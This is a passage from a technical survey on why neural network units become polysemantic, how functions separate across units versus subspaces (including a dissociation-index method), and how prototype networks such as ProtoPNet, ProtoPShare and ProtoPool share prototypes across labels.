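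Two features that share one dimension can be represented almost as well as if each had its own. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this case for features that are either present (1) or absent (0). The activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$, so a positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second. This fails only when both are present, because $h$ is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both occur in 0.25% of inputs, with two errors each time, which averages 0.005 errors per input. A network that stored only the first feature and always treated the second as absent would average 0.05 errors per input, ten times as many. In this comparison, sharing is better whenever each feature occurs in less than half of the inputs.

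Recovering the features this accurately requires a nonlinear step that separates positive from negative values, because a linear readout can explain at most half of each feature's variance. With a linear head directly on this activation, the second feature would lower the score of any label that the first one raises, even if the two features are unrelated.

Which features share? In the solution with the lowest loss, Scherlis and colleagues found, a little extra capacity would be worth the same amount, $\lambda$, to every feature that has part of a dimension. They then solved a toy model exactly. Its target is $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome depends on their kurtosis $\kappa = E[x_i^4]$, which is high for features that are usually absent. For $\kappa > 3$:

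| Importance of the feature | Outcome |
|---|---|
| $v_i > \lambda$ | It gets a dimension to itself |
| $2\lambda/(\kappa-1) < v_i < \lambda$ | It shares dimensions with other features |
| $v_i < 2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$ | The network ignores it |

Suppose a feature is nonzero in a share $p$ of inputs, where it is equally likely to be $+1/\sqrt{p}$ or $-1/\sqrt{p}$. Its kurtosis is $1/p$. At $p = 10\%$, features with an importance between $0.22\lambda$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions. If $p$ is a third or more, the middle row disappears, and the most important features each get a dimension until the dimensions run out.

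This 2022 result comes from a toy model, and its exact thresholds depend on independent features and squared activations. Networks with two layers and other activation functions followed a similar pattern in the paper's experiments. The toy model has only one output, so limited capacity can cause units to mix features even without a second label. Extra labels add to the pressure to mix features by making more concepts useful.

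### Correlated features

Concepts in real data are rarely independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by training autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. Each input showed which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. The autoencoders used overlapping directions for words that often appear together, so the presence of "December" helped to rebuild "Christmas". Such overlap adds noise when features are unrelated, but when they are correlated, one feature is a reasonable basis for guessing the other.

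Words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but became clear again when training penalised large weights. The penalty favours overlap because storing $d$ features separately takes a total squared weight of about $d$, while projecting them onto $m$ shared dimensions takes only $m$.

A smaller experiment used twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network reproduced the circle. With six to ten, it stored features in opposite pairs, as in the one-dimensional example. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension, so none overlapped. Correlation therefore affected which features overlapped, but whether they overlapped at all depended on a narrow layer or a penalty on weights.

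Tools for finding features can also introduce some mixing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows mathematically that sparse autoencoders merge features that often occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features each present in 90% of inputs occur together in 81% of them.

### When single units specialise

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked when the cheapest code gives each unit only one variable. Their argument starts from activations that cannot be negative. A unit that encodes a variable running from −1 to 1 needs a constant of at least 1 added to it. A unit that encodes the sum of two such variables needs a constant large enough to offset the lowest sum in the data. If the variables are uncorrelated with mean 0, the mixed unit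 uses less energy than two separate units when

$$b_{\text{mixed}}^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

where each $b$ is the constant that the unit needs. If both variables are sometimes −1 in the same input, the lowest sum is −2, and the mixed unit costs 4 against 2 for the separate ones. If that combination never occurs and the lowest sum is −1, the mixed unit costs only 1.

Whether the best code keeps variables in separate units depends heavily on which combinations of extreme values occur in the data. The full theorem also includes the correlations between pairs of variables, but the best code is guaranteed to keep the variables separate if every pair takes all four combinations of its highest and lowest values. In one test, Dorrell and colleagues removed a single data point, and the best code changed from separate to mixed.

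The proof assumes a linear autoencoder with more units than variables, no negative activations, a penalty on activations and weights, and perfect reconstruction. Nonlinear networks behaved similarly in experiments. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. When the data included all combinations of these two variables, the hidden units separated them. When the extreme combinations were removed, the units mixed the variables. They mixed them less when the variables were just as dependent on each other but those combinations remained. Without the penalties and the ban on negative activations, the units did not separate the variables even when the variables were independent.

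Applied to labels, the theory implies that correlation alone is not enough to make a code mix two labels. Consolidation and atelectasis often occur together, but each also occurs alone and many X-rays show neither, so a code of this kind would keep them separate. No image shows a goldfinch that is not a bird, so mixing "bird" and "goldfinch" could be more efficient. However, because the theory requires perfect reconstruction, it is too sensitive to rare cases. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the code ignored very unlikely combinations.

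A network can also develop mixed units because they learn faster. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, trained a network to list the properties of an object in one of three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. The network had more hidden units than it needed, and training penalised neither specialised nor mixed units, yet no unit served only one context. One group of units was active in all three contexts, and three other groups were each active in two. In tests with up to five contexts, the other groups were each active in all contexts but one.

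In their explanation, how fast a group of units learns depends on the strongest correlation pattern between the inputs and outputs available to it, measured by the largest singular value of the correlation matrix. Removing inputs or outputs can never raise that value, so broader groups reduce the error sooner. Each group also produces some wrong outputs, which the other groups cancel. Ablating one group would leave some of the others' wrong outputs uncancelled, so it could damage properties that the group was not needed for.

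The exact solution assumes that the correlation matrices of the data have the same axes and that the network's weights line up with them. The task was also small and artificial, and the loss was squared error. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the weights lined up at different times in different runs, but the units were still active in several contexts.

The two theories describe different solutions, although they seem to conflict because the units mixed even when every object appeared in every context. Dorrell and colleagues describe the solution with the lowest penalty, while Jarvis and colleagues describe the solution that training without penalties reaches fastest. Which theory better describes a large network depends on how its developers trained it.

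Other experiments show that the outcome depends on such choices. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), a network trained on five arithmetic tasks under a penalty that favours few connections developed sets of weights selective for particular tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports on networks trained on eleven simple cognitive tasks. For two very different tasks, 74% of the units specialised in one or the other with softplus, an activation function that is never negative, but only 30% did with tanh, which can be negative. Both versions scored above 95% on every task. Two functions can still be separate when few units specialise, because they can occupy different directions across the same units.

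### Telling the causes apart

Two labels may share a unit because the layer is too small, because the labels are correlated, or because the concept really is evidence for both. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much scarce capacity and its rival explanations each contribute to polysemantic units in a trained model. Retraining under changed conditions would help to separate the causes:

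| Cause | What the unit responds to | Retrain with a wider layer | Retrain with the labels made independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce capacity | Unrelated things that rarely occur together | The sharing decreases | Little changes |
| Correlated labels | A sign of one label that often accompanies the other | The weight to the second label can remain | The weight to the second label disappears |
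| Real use for both | One thing that is evidence for each label | The sharing can remain | The sharing remains |

To make two labels independent, a researcher can resample the training data so that atelectasis is equally common with and without consolidation. A sign that appears only with consolidation is then no help in predicting atelectasis, so there is no reason for a weight from that sign to the atelectasis label. But an opacity that appears with either finding still helps predict both, so there is still reason for a weight from it to each label. If each finding is present in half of the resampled X-rays, three quarters of the X-rays show the opacity. Each finding is present in two thirds of those and in none of the others.

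Widening the layer is less conclusive on its own, because Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between correlated features also disappears when the layer is wide enough. The arrangement of the features gives a further clue. Scarce capacity tends to put features that rarely occur together in opposite directions, whereas correlation puts features that often occur together in similar directions.

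Comparing two tasks' gradients requires no retraining, but it works only if both gradients come from the same samples. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) treats a positive cosine between the gradients as a sign of shared mechanisms and a negative one as a sign of competing demands. When the study divided a set of chemical compounds among the tasks, the cosines became steadily worse at predicting how the tasks were related.

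Even when computed on the same samples, the cosine cannot distinguish labels that are correlated from a concept that helps both. The pushes on the hazy opacity agree whenever both findings are present, regardless of why they occur together. They oppose each other whenever only one is present, even if the opacity is good evidence for both. So a negative cosine on an X-ray with only one finding does not show that sharing the concept was a mistake.

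Some sharing has none of these three causes. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that it can start by chance, when the random initial weights align two features with the same unit and training strengthens the overlap. If each of 256 features initially aligned best with a random one of 4,096 units, about eight pairs would share a unit, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Retraining from different initial weights should then produce different pairs, whereas a concept that serves both labels should reappear.

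Noise during training is another cause. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random units at each step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) calculate in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that if each of $N$ layers loses a share $D$ of its units, a code without redundancy keeps only $(1-D)^N$ of its capacity, while an error-correcting code can keep $1-D$. With 20% dropout in five layers, those shares are 33% and 80%. The error-correcting code spreads each feature over many units, so each unit takes part in several features, and a wider layer would not necessarily change this.

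A unit can also seem to encode several things when it encodes only one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects, and each unit encoded only one of them. Because the objects' positions were correlated, an analyst who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the units for the third encoded a mixture of those two. Similarly, a unit that seems to serve two diagnoses may detect a third condition that often accompanies them and has no label in the data.

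## Separation in single units and in directions

A network may compute two variables separately even if a single unit responds to both, because each variable may have its own direction in activation space, with every unit contributing to both directions. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) therefore describes neural activity by both its modularity and its geometry. Modularity is the extent to which neurons fall into groups with similar responses. Geometry is the arrangement of the activity patterns, which stays the same under rotation even though the rotation changes what each neuron responds to.

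### Two functions in two units

Take an invented network that watches coloured dots and reports both their movement and their colour. Let $m$ be the evidence for rightward movement and $c$ the evidence for red, with negative values meaning leftward and green. Unit 1 has the activation $m + c$ and unit 2 has $m - c$, so both units respond to both variables. The motion head takes half the sum of the two activations, and the colour head takes half their difference. For an input with $m = 3$ and $c = 1$:

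| Removed | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Motion output | Colour output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Motion direction | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour direction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Silencing either unit distorts both outputs, and silencing unit 1 changes the reported colour from red to green. But motion lies along the direction in which both units rise together, and colour lies along the direction in which unit 1 rises while unit 2 falls. These directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each variable its own axis. Removing either new axis removes its variable and leaves the other unchanged.

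A rotation cannot always separate concepts into single units. If unit 1 carries $m + c$ and unit 2 carries only $c$, the motion and colour directions are 45 degrees apart, and the motion head has to subtract unit 2 from unit 1. Silencing unit 2 removes the colour output, but the motion output rises from 3 to 4 because unit 1 still contains the colour evidence. A rotation would preserve the 45-degree angle, so separating the two concepts takes a more general linear map, with "unit 1 minus unit 2" and "unit 2" as the new coordinates.

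### Units, rotations and linear maps

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, by Saha, Bergen and Khosla, turns these cases into a test with three levels. For a layer with activations $h$, the method looks for a matrix $Q$ that divides the transformed activations into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first block should serve function A and the second function B. The residual block holds everything else. The levels differ in the matrices they allow:

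| Level | Allowed map | How training finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A permutation, which only sorts units into groups | It learns a soft assignment of units to positions, then rounds it to the nearest permutation |
| Orthogonal | A rotation, which keeps all lengths and angles | It adjusts a matrix of free numbers and applies a formula that always produces a rotation |
| Linear | Any invertible map with a bounded condition number | It combines two rotations with a set of positive stretching factors |

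A map's condition number is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest, so the bound limits how much the map can magnify faint patterns relative to strong ones. Every permutation preserves lengths and angles, and every rotation is invertible, so each level includes the one before.

For networks with explicit tasks, training fits $Q$ together with two linear readouts. One readout must give the right answers for task A from $z_A$ alone, and the other must do the same for task B from $z_B$. In the final test, Saha and colleagues run the original network without these readouts. At every time step, they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, and convert the result back with $Q^{-1}$. The network then continues from the altered state and produces its own answers.

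A double dissociation requires that removing $z_A$ harms only task A and removing $z_B$ harms only task B. The dissociation index (DDI) measures how close a network comes. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the accuracy that each task loses when its own subspace is removed, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ the accuracy that it loses when the other task's subspace is removed. Then

$$\text{DDI} = \min(t_A, t_B) - \max(s_A, s_B)$$

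and a negative result counts as zero. The index compares the weaker of the two intended effects with the worse of the two side effects, so one clean ablation cannot make up for one that damages both tasks.

One experiment used ten networks that saw noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal telling them which of the two to report. After a linear map, the average accuracies were:

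| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the worse side effect is 0.036, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. Guessing between two answers scores 50%, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 on this task. The index was close to zero at the unit level and after a rotation. These networks therefore resemble the second invented case, where the directions are not at right angles.

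Each function also needed more than one direction. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single axis that best predicted each type of evidence, motion and colour. These axes explained 77% and 76% of the variance respectively, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The index levelled off only when each subspace had about 15 to 20 of the layer's 256 dimensions. A probe may therefore predict a concept accurately from a direction that the network does not need.

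### Eleven tasks in one network

The main experiment used the eleven-task networks from the previous section, whose tasks are modelled on experiments with animals. In the Anti task, the network receives one stimulus and has to respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it receives two stimuli and has to respond towards the stronger one. The two tasks share only the step of producing a response. This is the pair for which most units specialised with softplus but few did with tanh.

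| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit scores come from ranking units by how much more their activity varied in one task than in the other. A learned grouping of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08, so a poor choice of units does not explain the low score. The tanh network still separated the two functions, though less cleanly than the softplus network. A response in a random direction would count as correct a fifth of the time, so the index would be about 0.8 if both tasks were reduced to random responses without side effects.

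Earlier experiments with such tasks found clusters of specialised units in networks with softplus, but not in those with tanh. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) suggested that tanh networks have the same clusters, but in directions that do not line up with units. Their evidence was that activity varied in similar patterns across task phases, whichever activation function the network used. The ablations by Saha and colleagues add interventional evidence for the same conclusion.

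Driscoll and colleagues also offer a reason for the difference. Computations that could interfere with each other need subspaces at right angles. If activations cannot be negative and training penalises high activity, the best arrangement aligns those subspaces with the unit axes. This agrees with the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, in which separate units incur a smaller penalty because activations cannot be negative.

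The clusters of units corresponded to steps that several tasks use. One such step is remembering a direction, which the network does with a ring of stable states, one for each direction. Several memory tasks used the same ring. Silencing a cluster that was active in the "respond in the opposite direction" tasks impaired those tasks but barely changed the network's activity in a matching task without the reversal. Even much larger networks without noise reused such steps, so the sharing does not seem to result from limited capacity.

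If the separable parts are steps, two tasks that share a step should be hard to separate. Saha and colleagues found this when they compared DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli and with one that adds stimuli to ignore. The best index over all the linear maps they tried was 0.05 for both pairs in the softplus network and nearly zero in the tanh network. All three tasks depend on comparing two stimuli, so no change of axes can remove that comparison from one task and leave it intact for another.

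### Shared subspaces in monkeys

Recordings from animals also show mixed neurons alongside subspaces that serve several tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys to look at a coloured shape and respond with an eye movement. The three tasks had overlapping parts:

| Task | What the monkey judges | Possible responses |
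|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

Individual neurons in all five recorded brain regions responded to mixtures of colour, shape, task and response. A classifier trained to read the colour category from activity in the prefrontal cortex during C2 also worked during C1, where the same colour required a different eye movement. A classifier for the response also transferred between S1 and C1. On individual trials, the strength of the colour signal predicted the later response signal.

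The colour subspace has one meaning and serves two tasks, so it is a shared concept in the sense used earlier. Red means "look to the lower right" in C1 and "look to the upper right" in C2, so someone who reads "red" from the subspace cannot tell which movement will follow without knowing the task.

Tafazoli and colleagues found that the monkeys' prefrontal cortex strengthened whatever the current task needed and weakened the rest. When colour was irrelevant, for example, the colour signal shrank. The monkeys' months of practice could instead have prevented interference by giving each task its own representation. Sharing was not universal, since colour signals in the other regions transferred between tasks weakly and late, or not at all. The study relied on decoding and did not test what the animals would have done without the shared subspace.

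### Does the map find the separation or create it?

A dissociation might mean little if it comes from a map that can stretch and tilt the activation space. In the extreme case, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In their experiments, such maps perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to language models with random, untrained weights. The strength of this kind of evidence therefore depends on how tightly the map is restricted.

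Saha and colleagues tested whether their linear maps were too flexible. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same stretching factors and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Together with the failures on overlapping tasks, these results are good evidence that linear flexibility alone does not produce a dissociation. However, the procedure does favour finding one, because training in the eleven-task experiment kept whichever version of the map caused the largest selective losses on a preliminary measure. The final scores came from 500 new trials per task.

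Removing a subspace can also have effects that do not reflect how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a network's activation with its value from another input. Suppose unit 1 follows a concept but does not influence the output, while unit 2 controls the output but is always 0. When the concept is present, the activations are (2, 0). Removing the direction in which both units rise together leaves (1, −1), so the output changes even though the network never used the concept. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports such effects for learned patches in ordinary language models, and compares each patch with replacing the whole activation at the same place. In the example, replacing the whole activation would leave unit 2 at 0 and the output unchanged, which would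 show that the earlier change came from removing the direction.

Saha and colleagues train their readouts to find a subspace that contains the answer to a task, and use its effect on the network's behaviour only to choose among saved versions. An illusion is therefore less likely than with a map trained directly to change behaviour, but the random and shuffled controls do not rule one out.

Training also requires labelled examples of both functions, so the method can test a suspected separation but cannot reveal a function that nobody labelled. An unlabelled function would remain in the residual or be spread over the named blocks. In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual lowered both accuracies to about 72%, so even there the two named subspaces did not contain everything the tasks needed.

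Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces without using labels. Their method searches for a rotation that places each activation close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. Each subspace is meant to hold one set of alternatives, such as the possible identities of the previous word. Only one alternative can be true at a time, so the activations in that subspace lie along a few lines. Mixing two such sets in one subspace would spread the activations out.

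They tested the method on five pieces of information that the small language model GPT-2 is known to use. They patched each subspace and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, where 0 means an even spread. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for a random rotation. People still have to work out what each subspace means. Because the method considers only rotations, it would probably miss a separation like the one in the motion and colour networks.

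### Weaker evidence from vision and language

Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to networks trained by others, using pairs of inputs instead of task answers. For vision, they repainted photographs in many artistic styles. Training brought images of the same scene together in a content subspace and images of the same style together in a style subspace. Each test image had 99 others in its style, so they counted how many of its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace shared that style.

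When the map could only group units in Swin-Base, an image classifier, an image's neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 1.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. For content, the corresponding ratios were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Shuffled labels gave ratios close to 1. Most other types of network showed the same progression, but in the ResNet family both ratios stayed below 1.3 even after a linear map. In the language model GPT-2 XL, sentence structure and meaning did not separate when the map could only group units, but they separated clearly after a linear map.

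These tests locate information in the networks but don't check how the networks perform without it. This matters because in the motion and colour networks, removing the axes that predicted each variable well had almost no effect. Saha and colleagues identify the missing experiment as removing the content subspace to see whether the model loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

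*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that ablating a small subspace in language models reduced accuracy on logical inference to about chance, while general knowledge, working memory and multiplication largely survived. Ablation gives stronger evidence of separation than retrieval does, but this result is a single dissociation. Logical inference might be easier to disrupt than the other tasks. Ruling that out would require finding a second subspace whose removal harms another task but spares logical inference.

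Units in language models can also be fairly selective. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the neurons most important to particular tasks from six models. Removing neurons important for language tasks lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% in other domains. Broad domains such as language and physical reasoning may use separate units even where narrower functions, such as processing sentence structure and meaning, do not.

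### Explanations that list units

The first invented network shows how a list of units can mislead. Its two outputs are

$$\text{motion} = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3 \qquad\qquad \text{colour} = 0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 2 = 1$$

Unit 1 contributes 2 to each output and ranks first in both explanations. A reader would conclude that the network uses the same evidence for both answers. In terms of directions, the motion output depends only on the motion direction and the colour output only on the colour direction, so the two explanations have nothing in common.

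When the same units appear in the explanations of two labels, the labels may or may not depend on the same concept. Finding out requires searching for separating directions, then using ablations to measure the effect on both labels. If the search succeeds, an explanation in terms of those directions removes the ambiguity. Engineers can also use the directions to change one output without damaging the other, which they could not do by silencing units in the tanh network. If the search fails at every level, as it did for DM1 and its variants, the labels may share a concept, and the explanation has to include how that concept affects each of them. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the functions might be separable only by a nonlinear map or by a linear one that training did not find.

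## Prototype networks with shared prototypes

In most networks, labels share concepts in the hidden layers, and researchers have to search for them. In a prototype network, the sharing is visible in the last layer, which has a separate weight from each prototype to each label. Designers can also decide whether labels may share prototypes. ProtoPNet, the 2019 network that made this approach popular, assigns each prototype to a single label, but several of its successors let labels share them.

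### One prototype, one label

ProtoPNet computes the score of a label in four steps, which Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) set out in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, one per patch. Schlinge and colleagues used 7 × 7 patches, with 128 numbers in each vector.
2. The prototype layer compares every patch vector $z$ with every prototype $p_m$, a vector of the same length, and converts the distance between them into a similarity.
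3. For each prototype, the layer keeps the highest similarity anywhere in the image. This is the prototype's activation, $a_m$.
4. The last layer adds up the weighted activations, like the simple heads described earlier.

The activation is

$$a_m = \max_z \log\frac{\lVert z-p_m\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_m\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype has a similarity of 9.2. The similarity falls to 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1 and to 0.7 at a squared distance of 1, so only close matches contribute much.

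Two additional losses tie each prototype to its label. For an image with label $y$, let $P_y$ be the set of prototypes assigned to that label. Then

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\min_{p\in P_y}\min_z\lVert z-p\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{separation}}=-\min_{p\notin P_y}\min_z\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

The cluster loss reduces the distance between the closest pair of an image patch and a prototype of the correct label. The separation loss pushes the image's patches away from the nearest prototype of any other label. In the last layer, each prototype starts with a weight of 1 to its own label and −0.5 to each other label. A later training step, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its label, so that the explanation can show a real patch. A penalty on the last layer then shrinks the weights to other labels.

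The rule makes it clear which label a prototype stands for, but it produces many near-duplicates. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) give the example of two sparrow species that each have their own prototype for the eye. The separation loss pushes such prototypes apart even when they show the same thing. With ten prototypes per label, a network for 200 bird species needs 2,000 prototypes, and nothing in it records that two species look alike.

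### Merging prototypes

ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes that behave alike. It compares two prototypes by their activations over all training images:

$$\text{similarity}(p,\tilde p)=\frac{1}{\sum_x\big(a_p(x)-a_{\tilde p}(x)\big)^2}$$

At each step, the method merges a fixed share of the most similar pairs, such as 5%. It deletes one prototype of each pair, adds the deleted prototype's weights to those of the other, and retrains the last layer. In one case, eighteen prototypes from seventeen bird species became a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

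ProtoPShare classified 74.7% of the birds correctly after reducing its prototypes from 2,000 to 400. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start reached 72.6%. A third network, in which every label could use all 400 prototypes throughout training, reached 68.3%. Rymarczyk and colleagues note that this network's explanations are unclear because every prototype belongs to every label.

Merging provably cannot change a prediction if the winning label's lead is large enough. Each merged prototype can shift a score by at most $\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how close the two prototypes must be. This bound never exceeds 0.81, so if each label loses at most one prototype, a lead of 1.62 is always enough. The proof requires the two prototypes to be close together in the network's activation space, so it does not cover merges of similar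 prototypes that are far apart. Finding such pairs is the method's main attraction.

Merging leaves the surviving prototype's vector unchanged, so it does not make that prototype polysemantic. However, the similarity measure ignores where in the image each prototype matched, so it would count a belly prototype and a wing prototype as alike if they were always strong in the same photographs. A species could then lose its wing prototype and get another species' belly prototype instead. Of 285 answers from a survey of 57 people, 195 favoured pairs chosen by this measure as more consistent, 61 favoured pairs chosen by distance in activation space, and 29 were undecided. The merged prototypes therefore usually look alike to people.

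The shared prototypes also show which labels the network treats as similar. In a network trained on 196 car models, the Audi S5 coupé shared four prototypes with the convertible version and none with an Acura saloon.

### A common pool

ProtoPool, which Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, allows sharing from the beginning. It has one pool of prototypes for all labels, and each label has ten slots to fill from it. Slot $l$ holds a probability $q_{lm}$ for every prototype $m$ in the pool, and its activation is the weighted average

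$$g_l=\sum_m q_{lm}\,a_m$$

During training, the probabilities in each slot gradually concentrate on a single prototype. An extra loss penalises overlap between the slots of one label, so that they end up with different prototypes. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the image from its highest similarity, which favours prototypes that match one small area over those that match everywhere.

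ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on the 200 bird species with 202 prototypes, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655. On the cars, ProtoPool reached 89.3% with 195 prototypes, compared with 86.1% for a ProtoPNet with 1,960. The advantage depends on the underlying image network. With DenseNet-121, ProtoPool scored 73.6% on the birds and ProtoPNet scored 79.2%.

In an example from Rymarczyk and colleagues, two yellow birds, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, share four prototypes for yellow feathers, and each species has three more that the other lacks. If the shared prototypes have equal weights for both species, they cannot explain the choice between the two. When projecting a prototype, ProtoPool takes the nearest patch from any label that uses it, so the explanation for a Wilson's warbler may show feathers from a prothonotary warbler.

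The ProtoPool paper states that, in the car networks, most prototypes serve five labels, some serve more than thirty, and the average is 2.73. These figures are hard to reconcile. If more than half of the prototypes served five labels and the rest at least one, the average would be above 3. The architecture suggests an even higher average, because 196 labels with ten slots each make 1,960 assignments, or about ten for each of the 195 prototypes. An average of 2.73 would mean that most slots were empty or that the number measures something else. The paper is good evidence that sharing is common and uneven, but its average is not reliable enough to compare with other networks.

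PIP-Net shares prototypes in a different way. It uses each channel of the last convolutional layer as a prototype, with no separate prototype vectors, and a softmax over the channels makes each patch belong mostly to one prototype. It first learns the prototypes without labels, as in the "sun or dog" example, and then connects them to labels with non-negative weights. A prototype with weights to two species can therefore raise both scores but lower neither, and a species can score highest only if it has additional evidence of its own.

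### Purity

A prototype that serves many labels may still have one clear meaning. Researchers usually measure this on bird photographs with purity, the body-part test that Nauta and colleagues used. Purity is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the same body part, averaged over all prototypes. On training images, ProtoPNet scored 0.44, ProtoPool 0.35, and ProtoTree, which arranges shared prototypes in a decision tree, 0.13. ProtoPool's score means that the most common body part typically appeared in only three or four of a prototype's ten best patches.

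PIP-Net also shares its prototypes but scored higher, even with the older image network, so sharing alone does not explain the low scores. How a network learns its prototypes seems to matter more than whether labels share them. Users can also help repair mixed prototypes after training. In YoursProtoP, they point out prototypes that combine several parts so that the network can split them. Splitting ten prototypes this way raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90.

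Purity has three limitations. It penalises prototypes that represent a colour, such as the "anything bright blue" ones mentioned earlier. It is calculated from only the ten best matches, although a prototype also contributes to the class score when it matches less well. It also doesn't take labels into account, so the belly prototype that ProtoPShare made for seventeen species could have a purity of 1 and still leave seventeen possible answers.

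The second of these may be serious. Schlinge and colleagues measured which body parts each prototype highlighted over the whole test set. Agreement was low for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, though slightly higher for PIP-Net. They conclude that a prototype typically stands for several concepts across the test images. Their PIP-Net used a 7 × 7 grid instead of the original 28 × 28, so each highlighted area covered more of the bird, which may account for some of the difference.

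*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 user study by Davoodi and colleagues in which ProtoPool was significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet. Ambiguity from sharing prototypes could explain this result, but so could ProtoPool's use of image backgrounds. In the comparison by Schlinge and colleagues, its highlighted areas overlapped the background more than those of the other networks. Leaves and sky appear behind many species, so a small pool of shared prototypes may be more likely to include them.

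ProtoPool's own survey looks more favourable because its participants answered an easier question. Forty people rated how salient the highlighted feature was on a scale from 1 to 5, and a feature can be salient even if nobody can tell which of five species it supports. The average rating was 3.66 for ProtoPool, 2.87 for ProtoTree and 2.85 for ProtoPool without the step that subtracts the average similarity.

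### When an image has several labels

ProtoPNet's two losses assume that each image has exactly one label. If an X-ray shows both consolidation and atelectasis, the consolidation label requires it to be close to a consolidation prototype and far from the atelectasis prototypes, while the atelectasis label requires the reverse. The losses therefore pull the same prototypes toward the image and push them away from it.

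Schlinge and colleagues adapt the losses by computing them once for each label that is present and taking the average. They regard this as consistent with the purpose of the original losses, but the formula keeps the conflict. Let $d_C$ and $d_A$ be the distances from the X-ray to its nearest consolidation prototype and its nearest atelectasis prototype. If the network has learned well, these are closer than the prototypes of any absent finding. The averaged losses are then

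$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\tfrac12\,(d_C^2+d_A^2) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{separation}}=-\tfrac12\,(d_A^2+d_C^2)$$

For this image, the separation loss is the negative of the cluster loss. ProtoPool gives the cluster loss a weight of 0.8 and the separation loss a weight of 0.08, so the push cancels only a tenth of the pull. The larger problem is that the separation loss is supposed to keep the prototypes of absent findings away, but this image gives them no push.

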